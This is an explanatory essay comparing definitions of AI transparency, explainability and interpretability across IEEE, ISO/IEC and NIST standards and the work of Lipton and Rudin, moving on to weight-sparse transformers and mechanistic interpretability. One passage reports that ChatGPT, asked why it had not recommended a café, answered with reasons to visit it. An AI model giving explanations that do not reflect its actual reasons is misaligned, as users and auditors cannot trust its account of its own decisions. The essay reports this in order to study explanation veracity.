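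Level 4 adds hypothetical questions, such as "what would you do if …?" The officer could ask about the same applicant with one missed payment instead of two, and the answer would be 7. For a care robot, Winfield and colleagues suggest "what would you do if I fell down?" They expect the answers to help people predict how the robot will behave in situations they have not seen.

The draft left level 5 undefined. In the published standard, as Winikoff and colleagues quote it, level 5 is a "continuous explanation" that adapts to the context and to what the user needs to know. The system would presumably give the officer more detail about an unusual application than about a routine one.

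These levels are not cumulative. A designer may provide the interactive guide of level 2 without the manual of level 1. Meeting level 4 for users therefore doesn't guarantee that the system can answer "why did you do that?", so an assessor has to list every level the system meets, not just the highest.

A level number also has meaning only within its own scale. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes six levels, also numbered 0 to 5. A system reaches level 2 on that scale when it recognises by itself that some behaviour needs explaining and then explains it, which none of IEEE's first four user levels require. Hypothetical questions, which are level 4 for IEEE, appear in the paper's description of level 5. A company that advertises "level 2 explainability" could therefore mean an interactive manual, on IEEE's scale, or a system that decides when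 to explain itself, on the paper's.

### What a test of a level involves

IEEE expresses each level as a requirement, which a system meets only if the property is demonstrably present. According to Winfield and colleagues, the working group chose five levels as a compromise between fine distinctions and differences that people could notice. Level 1 requires things that a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. The higher levels deliberately go further, and Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics.

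The levels for accident investigators show the method at its most concrete. They do accumulate:

| Level | What the robot's maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
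| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

An assessor can check whether the log contains the commands and times. Level 4 is harder because engineers have to extract the reasons from the control system, which does not normally make them available. For a rule-based controller, the log could name the rule that applied. For a neural network, it isn't obvious what to log, since a full record of its arithmetic would be accurate but contain nothing an investigator would recognise as a reason.

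Winfield and colleagues ask whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges from them, and give deep neural networks as a possible case. The working group also disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or people needed an explanation. An explanation generated by the system is an interpretation of events and can introduce errors that a log would not contain. The standard doesn't settle this disagreement, but it provides mainly logs for investigators and explanations for users.

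### A hospital vacuum cleaner and a robot teddy bear

IEEE intends the levels for two purposes. A company can write a *System Transparency Specification* before building a product, stating which levels the product must reach. Anyone can carry out a *System Transparency Assessment* of an existing system. Winfield and colleagues demonstrate each on a different fictional product.

The specification is for nextVac, a maker of household vacuum-cleaning robots that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Its staff first visit such places and talk to healthcare workers, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. They then choose levels for each of the five audiences. The specification feeds into a first product design, which the company assesses for ethical risks using a British standard, BS 8611. The company repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

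The transparency assessment covers RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and a chatbot that runs over the internet. An earlier risk assessment found that children might become addicted to the bear or believe it cared for them, and that nobody could investigate an accident because the bear kept no log. The transparency assessment assumes the makers have since added a log.

| Audience | Levels nextVac specifies | Levels RoboTED meets |
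|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual for parents, and an online guide for parents and children |
| Public | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, its sensors are easy to spot, and the company publishes what data it stores | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Certifiers | 3: safety certification, an account of the validation, and a simulation of the robot | 2: toy-safety certification and an account of the validation |
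| Investigators | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions | 2: a log of inputs, commands and movements |
| Lawyers | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails | 2: an ethical risk assessment |

nextVac also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It does not require the robot to answer "why?" or "what if?", because the machine has only a few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. It does not require a log of reasons, because the robot doesn't learn. This is probably the most useful part of the exercise, since a company that merely promised to be "transparent" would never have to write these arguments down, and a hospital could not dispute them. There is one snag in the example. Level 3 for investigators requires a standard log format, and Winfield and colleagues note that robots in general did not yet have one.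 nextVac could have recorded the decisions, but at that time it would have struggled to meet the whole level.

RoboTED does not meet level 3 for users, so parents worried about something the bear told their child can consult the manual but cannot ask the bear why it said it. The log would record inputs and movements but not the reasons for the chatbot's words. The risk assessment had named over-trust by children and parents as a hazard, so there is a good case that this toy needs level 3 more than the vacuum cleaner does. The IEEE levels show the omission but do not require the makers to correct it. Winfield and colleagues leave that decision to the ethical risk assessment.

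Under the draft, a system complies if it meets level 1 for any one audience, which is a very low minimum. A toy with no manual, log or safety certificate could comply just by announcing that it is a robot. Winfield and colleagues say that the statement "system x is compliant" would be misleading alone, and want developers to publish the levels for all five audiences.

### A "why?" function can give the wrong reason

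In the medical example from the published standard, clinicians receive levels 1 to 4, so they can ask the system both "why?" and "what if?" Winikoff and colleagues object that the assessment doesn't record how the system derives its explanations, or how anyone could know that an explanation matches the real reason. Their own scoresheet, which they offer as a complement to IEEE's, has a "veracity" section that covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them so.

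They also suggest an experiment in which the tester looks for two situations where the system behaves differently, but its explanation for one refers only to features that both share. Suppose the bank explains a refusal only by the applicant's three years in the job, but accepts another applicant who also has three years. That explanation cannot be the whole reason for the refusal. The test needs no access to the network, but an explanation that passes may still be false.

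Winikoff and colleagues applied their scoresheet to ChatGPT as a travel adviser. They found that it answered most kinds of question quite well, but they had no information on whether the answers reflected its actual reasons. In their transcripts, when they asked why it had not recommended a certain ice-cream café in Wellington, ChatGPT listed reasons to visit the café, which did not answer the question.

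A chatbot can respond to any "why did you do that?" with a fluent paragraph, so a feature that IEEE's working group regarded as ambitious for robots in 2021 is now easy to supply, though the paragraph proves little. An assessor who checked only whether the function exists would pass the chatbot. IEEE's definition rules out false information, so a careful assessor could still fail it, but would need a test for honesty from outside the user levels. The levels also don't cover whether users understand what they receive.

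### IEEE 2894 and P2976: methods to choose from, and a label to earn

In August 2024, IEEE released another document on explainability, IEEE 2894-2024, *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IEEE, 2024), which starts from techniques instead of audiences. It describes "explainable AI" (XAI), a research field that aims to make the results of AI systems easier for people to understand. It sorts XAI methods into types, matches each type to situations where it applies, and covers how to evaluate performance. Its use cases include healthcare and finance.

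According to IEEE's summary of the guide, AI lost explainability in the move to machine learning, and developers can restore it with suitable methods. This is very different from IEEE 7001, under which a carefully written manual is enough to earn a level. Under the guide, the bank's engineers would choose a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a score, apply it to the network and measure how well it performs. The scope includes tools for "tenable explanations", but an explanation can be defensible without being true. The measures it lists for the AI system include accuracy, security, privacy and resilience, most of which are also useful for assessing systems that explain nothing.

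IEEE's P2976 project, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), would go much further by setting the conditions that an AI method, algorithm, application or system must satisfy "to be recognized as explainable". It would also define partially explainable and "fully or strongly" explainable systems. If IEEE finishes the standard, the bank could use it to check whether its network qualifies.

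The project has been slow and has changed direction. IEEE authorised it in February 2021, under the title *Standard for XAI*, to run until the end of 2025. In an earlier description, IEEE said the standard was largely meant to help engineers move AI systems from one environment to another, and its scope included XML schemas, which are templates for exchanging data between programs. In November 2025, eight weeks before the authorisation ran out, IEEE approved the project again under its present title and dropped the schemas from the scope. In June 2026 the project was still active, but IEEE had not published the standard, so nobody could truthfully claim to conform to it. The working group's own page still showed the old title.

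The scope covers methods and algorithms as well as whole systems, so the final text will need to distinguish them. Otherwise, if the bank's scoring method qualified for a label, readers could take that label as a description of the bank's decisions.

### NIST: what happened, how, and why

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and it has no levels to pass. It distinguishes the three words by the question each answers: what happened in the system (transparency), how the system made a decision (explainability), and why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user (interpretability).

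For the applicant who scored 4 under the two-parameter formula, the three answers might be these:

- **What happened:** the system gave her a score of 4, the manager had raised the cut-off from 3 to 6 on Monday, and the bank refused the loan.
- **How:** the formula added two points for each of her five years in the job and subtracted three for each of her two missed payments.
- **Why:** the bank uses the score to judge how likely someone is to repay, and hers was lower than it now accepts.

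The first answer includes the manager because NIST's account of transparency covers who made decisions about deploying and using the system, and when. A strict reader of IEEE's definition could leave the manager out.

NIST describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of the system's purpose. ISO/IEC 22989 instead treats the question of why a system produced a result as one of explainability. The bank's letter listing the factors that weighed most answers that question, so it is a matter of explainability for ISO and IEC but has more to do with interpretability for NIST.

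The contrast with machine-learning research is sharper. A researcher who worked out what the units inside the bank's network compute would call this work interpretability. Under NIST's definitions it is explainability, because it describes a mechanism. It would contribute to interpretability only if it also helped someone understand what the score meant for the purpose at hand. A regulator using NIST's wording to ask the bank for "interpretability" might want a clear paragraph for applicants but receive a technical study of the network.

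NIST had used "explainable" more broadly two years earlier. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues proposed four properties:

1. *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful*: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
3. *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process that produced it.
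4. *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so any letter from the bank would satisfy it. A well-written letter naming a factor that the network ignored would satisfy the second principle but fail the third. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would satisfy the third but fail the second. Because the principles are separate, an auditor can record which one an explanation fails, whereas IEEE puts honesty, relevance to causes and meaningful form into a single definition. The third principle requires the explanation to be accurate, not the decision, so the bank can accurately explain a decision that was wrong.

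The fourth principle, knowledge limits, has little to do with explanation. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a loan-assessment application that is suitable only for salaried employees. Under this principle, the system should decline to score a self-employed applicant, or at least warn the loan officer, even if it could explain the score well. Neither ISO/IEC definition of explainability requires this.

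Under the second of NIST's 2021 principles, a system counted as explainable only if its explanations made sense to their audience, but the 2023 framework put what an output means to the user under interpretability. A company that says it uses "NIST's definition of explainability" therefore needs to name the document. A description of the mechanism that only engineers can follow could meet the 2023 definition but fall short of the 2021 principles if it was meant for applicants.

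## The view that interpretability belongs to the model itself

An organisation can satisfy most of the definitions from ISO, IEC, IEEE and NIST by supplying information about its system, for example in a manual or a letter. Many machine-learning researchers instead call a model interpretable only when a person can follow the model itself. The closest term in the standards is "intrinsic interpretability", in TS 6254.

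If the bank's staff can read the model, they can check whether the letter to an applicant matches what the model did. But "follow" is no more precise than "appropriate information", and researchers have used it to mean several different abilities.

### What it means to follow a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) examined researchers' common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model, such as the bank's two-parameter score, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton found that papers often claimed interpretability without defining it. He sorted the meanings he found into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws other useful information from a trained model. He then divided transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.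 A linear model that uses a thousand features of each applicant can have one of these three properties and lack another.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A loan officer can do this for the two-parameter score in a few seconds. The larger model would require a thousand multiplications, which would take her nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that a decision tree may have thousands of branches although any one applicant passes through only a dozen. The officer could then work out any applicant's result without understanding the whole tree, so he suggests separate versions of simulatability for the size of a model and for the work involved in one prediction.

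*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the small score, for example, a missed payment subtracts three points. The larger model can also be decomposable, even though nobody could simulate it, if its thousand features are plain facts about the applicant. It is not decomposable if engineers have built the features from complicated combinations of other data, because those inputs have no plain meaning.

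Even plain weights can be misleading. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its features also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, suppose the bank charges one late fee for each missed payment, and its model has a feature for each. "Minus three per missed payment" gives every applicant the same score as "minus six per missed payment, plus three per late fee". Someone who read the second version's weights would conclude that the bank rewards late fees.

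*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. The thousand-feature model does well here because it is linear, and mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet (barring exact duplicates such as the late fees). Deep networks offer no such guarantee. For the two-parameter score, transparency depends on how the numbers were chosen. If a program tried every pair of whole numbers from −10 to 10, anyone could check that it kept the best of the 441 pairs. If a manager chose the numbers, there is no training procedure to assess.

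Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A compact neural network can be easier to follow than a long rule list or a deep decision tree. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, which make it less decomposable, while the network can start from raw inputs that people recognise. He therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify the definition they are using. Unlike "our model is interpretable", a specific claim such as "a loan officer can calculate any score in a minute" can be tested.

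Lipton sees value in post-hoc explanations, which include written reasons, pictures of what a network has learned, similar past cases, and simple models that imitate a complicated one near a single input. A doctor may find similar cases useful even if they reveal nothing about how the model works, and the developer doesn't have to give up any accuracy to provide them. He observes that people have only this kind of interpretability, since nobody can inspect the mechanism behind a colleague's decision. But he also warns that admissions officers have justified choices with talk of "leadership" or "originality" that disguised racial or gender discrimination, and that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may likewise produce plausible but misleading ones.

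### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

Lipton lists the meanings of interpretability without insisting on one. But Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can read instead of explaining a black box.

She thinks the meaning of "interpretable" depends on the field. By her definition, it usually means that developers have restricted the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts, for example that risk should never fall as missed payments rise. For data in tables, she often favours sparse models, which have few terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

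Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that imitates most of the behaviour of a black box. Write f(x) for the network's decision on applicant x, and g(x) for the decision that the explanation predicts. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. If g(x) = f(x) for every possible applicant, the bank can discard the network and use the explanation.
2. If the bank still needs the network, g(x) must differ from f(x) for some applicants, and for them the explanation is wrong.
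3. Nobody knows in advance which applicants these are. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, so people can't rely on it, or on the network it is supposed to explain.

As part of the first step, Rudin also claims that the original model would then have been interpretable. That doesn't quite follow, because two models can give identical outputs by different calculations, as with the two ways of scoring late fees. Her practical advice still holds, since a bank has no reason to keep its network if a simple model always gives the same outputs.

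A more serious limit is that the argument applies only to explanations meant to cover every case. The explanation "Your missed payments lowered your score" is about only one applicant, and it can be true even though it leaves out almost everything the network does.

Rudin objects that such partial explanations can leave out too much to be useful. One popular method produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same. The map shows which part of the picture mattered but not why the network chose the dog. She also objects on grounds of faithfulness, because an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features.

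She doesn't insist that everyone affected by a model read all of it. A bank could refuse a loan if an applicant has "at least four bad past accounts", or "a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears", or meets any of several hundred other conditions. Few people would read the full list, but a rejected applicant needs only the condition that applied, which was enough by itself to decide the case. The bank's letter could be exactly right and no longer than it is now.

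### A three-rule model of reoffending

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone released from jail or prison will be arrested again within two years. The whole of it fits in four lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
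4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS produced it from data on people in Broward County, Florida. The program looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of past cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical theorems to rule out most of them unseen. It found the best list in under a minute.

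Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. She reports that the two have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data, although COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. The longer form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, for 130 entries, and about 3 per cent for the three that the rule list needs.

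Readers can find faults in the rule list within a minute or two. It predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. It also predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even those with no prior offences. A defence lawyer could raise either point in court. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not reflect how serious the current offence is, and many judges may not know this. A readable model can still be unfair, but people can see the rules it uses and argue about them.

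However, the comparison is weaker evidence against complicated models than it seems. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS without a machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. In the terms of TS 6254, COMPAS is a closed box but probably not an opaque one. The example shows that a secret model with 130 questions was no more accurate than four lines of rules, but not that four lines can replace a neural network.

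### Objections about accuracy, secrecy and purpose

The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues accept that performance trades off against transparency. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The real improvements came when the team read its models, noticed mistakes in the data and corrected them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

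Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data often allows many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. She calls this group the Rashomon set and hypothesizes that, if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She concedes that finding the simple model can be a very hard computing problem.

Her evidence is good for tables whose columns mean something, such as the bank's loan applications, and she limits her strongest claims to such data. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one sparrow's head and its throat resembles another's. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But ordinary layers still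 calculate the resemblance, so a person can see which heads were matched but not why they were scored as similar. Lipton warns that a general demand for transparency could exclude any model able to match people on complex tasks, and that doctors might get a model they trust but miss out on one that would improve care.

Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the objection from secrecy, since a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could read the model. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The bank would then at least have to build a readable score before telling the regulator that it needed a neural network.

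Companies also argue that people would game a model they could read. Rudin replies that a score people can game is probably a bad one, since they should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores. Such a score is hard to design. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who improve their ratio of debt to available credit by requesting a higher limit and spending the same as before, which makes them no more able to repay. The bank could drop the ratio from its score, but it might lose a useful predictor. Secrecy may therefore protect some accuracy, but that is a poor reason to hide the rest of the model.

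A more philosophical objection is that interpretability has no value in itself. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem only if it may prevent the models from working on new patients or from helping clinicians decide well. If a hospital could show that an opaque model did both, its opacity would not matter. Grote considers interpretable design alongside post-hoc explanation and "reliabilism", a strategy named after the philosophical idea that a reliable process can justify a belief.

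Advocates of readable models can reply that a model with a good record may still be dangerous to use. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Reading the model would have revealed this danger, but testing it on past records would not. This is a strong reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't always require the model to be simple. Rudin describes an X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which reflected the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. She concedes that "even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

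### Surveys that contradict each other

Researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability "a passive characteristic of a model", meaning how far the model makes sense to a human observer. They treat explainability as an active characteristic, which covers anything the model does to clarify its internal functions. By these definitions, the two-parameter score is interpretable even if the bank never explains it, while a neural network that comes with explanatory letters is explainable but not interpretable.

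*Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Disease Prevention*, a review of AI in health care, connects explainability, rather than interpretability, with a model's core logic. It connects interpretability with the intuition behind the model's outputs. It says people "may not be able to understand the internal logics" of an interpretable model, which conflicts with Rudin's use of the term.

The two surveys give almost the same definition to different words. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define *interpretability* as "the ability to explain or to provide the meaning in understandable terms". The health-care review reports that authors usually define *explainability* as the ability to "communicate with humans in understandable terms".

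Other researchers distinguish the terms differently. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define an interpretation as a representation of an algorithm's logic, and explainability as the user's ability to understand that logic. ISO and IEC nearly reverse this in their draft of TS 6254, in which an explanation is what someone produces and an interpretation is what a person understands. Kök, Okay and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things*, mix the two usages by linking interpretability to transparency but explainability to information about a model's inner workings. *What is Interpretability?* describes interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation" to make it easier to understand, so the explanation must come first.

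| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far the model makes sense to an observer | What the model does to clarify its internal functions |
| *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence in Disease Prevention* | The intuition behind the outputs, even if the internal logic stays obscure | Communication in understandable terms, related to the core logic |
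| Rosenfeld and Richardson | A representation of the algorithm's logic | The user's ability to understand that logic |
| Kök and colleagues | Being understandable to people, through transparency | Providing information about the inner workings |

The disagreement persists. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from March 2026, follows Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and gives shallow decision trees as an example of interpretable models. Three months later, *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* found no clear consensus and described an earlier survey that again tied explainability to a model's internal mechanics. A hospital that asks suppliers for an "interpretable" model could therefore receive a small decision tree or a network whose internal logic nobody understands, and either supplier could cite a published survey to justify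 the label.

Rudin would prefer not to use the word "explanation" for models that only approximate a black box. She suggests calling their output "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The bank would then tell an applicant that people with several missed payments tend to get low scores, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

### Language models built to be readable

Rudin's examples have a few rules or a handful of points, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters. Researchers can make a readable transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, by writing an ordinary program and using a tool called Tracr to translate it into the network's weights. But the result is readable only because a person wrote the program, so this method doesn't help with models that have to learn from data.

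*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to make trained models easier to read. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This sparsity leaves each neuron with few connections and discourages the model from spreading a single concept over many neurons.

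The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its error within a set limit, replacing each removed part's activity with its average. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers instead removed the circuit and kept everything else, performance on the task collapsed.

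One circuit with only nine connections determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, and a person can easily work through it without a computer. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

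Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Longer text dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on very long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen, which is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram.

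Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead for readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, which took about a day for each. Even in sparse models, some concepts remain spread over several neurons that also do other things.

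In Lipton's terms, the quotation-mark circuit is simulatable and decomposable, but the model that contains it is not simulatable, because reading ten million nonzero weights at one per second would take almost four months. The researchers found the circuits by analysing a finished model, much as a post-hoc method would. They are optimistic that someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task beforehand, since its components have only 41 connections, but they doubt this for the bracket circuit.

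In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can understand one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. For example, if removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010 and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.001, the rule has recovered 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only in the other places should recover very little; otherwise, the rule has missed places where the weight matters. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent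 of the effect, restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

On a single fresh sample of text, 35 per cent of the nonzero weights tested in one of OpenAI's sparse models had a rule that passed. The figure fell to 15 per cent when results had to be reliable over ten further samples. A sparse model trained on children's stories reached 9.6 per cent on the stricter test, compared with 1.5 per cent for its dense counterpart and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

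Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, which is less than decomposability requires. To understand how the dense language models already in use work internally, researchers have to reverse-engineer networks that nobody designed to be interpretable.

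## Mechanistic interpretability: finding the computation inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the computation a trained neural network performs. Researchers examine the network's weights and its *activations*, the numbers its units produce while processing an input, to work out what the parts do. They study the network itself, not a simpler replacement of the kind Rudin recommends, and they want to know more than which inputs go with which outputs.

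*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. This definition is based on what someone can do with the knowledge, whereas ISO and IEC's criterion is whether a given audience comprehends the reasons for a system's behaviour. In practice, the person using the knowledge is nearly always a specialist.

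The bank's network may have learned to give lower scores to people who live on certain streets without anyone at the bank knowing. A mechanistic interpretability researcher could look for activity inside the network that corresponds to those streets, find out which inputs cause it, and suppress it to see whether those people's scores rise. If they did, the bank would have new evidence to disclose about how the network uses address.

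Guessing how a network works from the outside is unreliable because networks often solve problems in ways people would not. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Mechanistic interpretability aims to learn how a network solves a whole class of problems, whereas older methods such as saliency maps try to explain one decision at a time.

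### Curves, dogs and cars

The name comes from Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020, when he worked at OpenAI. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

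- The basic units of a network are *features*. Each one is a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and sometimes it is a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into *circuits*, and people can read algorithms from these circuits.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Feature" already meant an input in machine learning, such as the number of missed payments. Olah's features are inside the network, and researchers have to find them.

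Olah and colleagues collected seven kinds of evidence that some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classification network, detect curves at a particular angle. Images optimized to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most contained curves at the expected angle, and as the researchers rotated them, its activation gradually fell and the detector for the next angle became active. The weights showed that the network builds the detector from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, connected to it by positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. Finally, the researchers used their explanation of the detector to set all the weights of a new one by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

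The handmade detector is the most convincing evidence, because someone who had misread the weights would be unlikely to build a working copy. However, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the curve neurons, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights do.

They also proposed a general way to test whether someone understands a circuit, by having them predict what will change when they edit its weights. This makes claims about circuits falsifiable, but those claims cover much less than claims about what the whole network does. If the bank's engineers verified a circuit that detects missed payments, they would still have to trace its effects through the rest of the network to explain a score.

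Many neurons have more than one meaning, and researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them combines 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings, and nobody can interpret these separately.

Olah and colleagues found a likely reason in how the network handles cars. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This arrangement, called *superposition*, lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Here it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

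### Taking a layer apart

Because of superposition, researchers now usually look for combinations of neurons. They run the network on a large amount of text and record the activations in one layer at every *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. They then train a second, much smaller network on these recordings. The most common kind is a *sparse autoencoder*, which turns each list of activations h into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from f. A typical version computes

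f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ĥ is the rebuilt list, and the W's and b's are weights and offsets that the autoencoder learns. Each entry of f says how active one feature is, and each column of W_d gives that feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at one. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges a price λ for every unit of feature activity.

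Suppose a layer of the bank's network has only two neurons, and their activations for one applicant are (3, 4). The autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third direction alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, which uses a single feature. If the third direction is active mainly for applicants who are usually far into their overdrafts, the researchers have a simple description of what the layer represents, even though three features share its two neurons.

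The training objective does not measure whether the rest of the network uses the third direction. Later layers may respond to the two neurons separately, which would make the neat description an artefact of the penalty. Researchers therefore have to test whether later layers use the direction.

Researchers first describe the feature, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If those inputs all come from applicants on certain streets, a reasonable hypothesis is that the feature represents living on one of those streets. Sharkey and colleagues insist that this description remains a hypothesis until someone has validated it.

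The next task is to trace which features drive which others. For a given input, researchers can estimate

contribution of A to B ≈ (activity of A) × (change in B per unit change in A)

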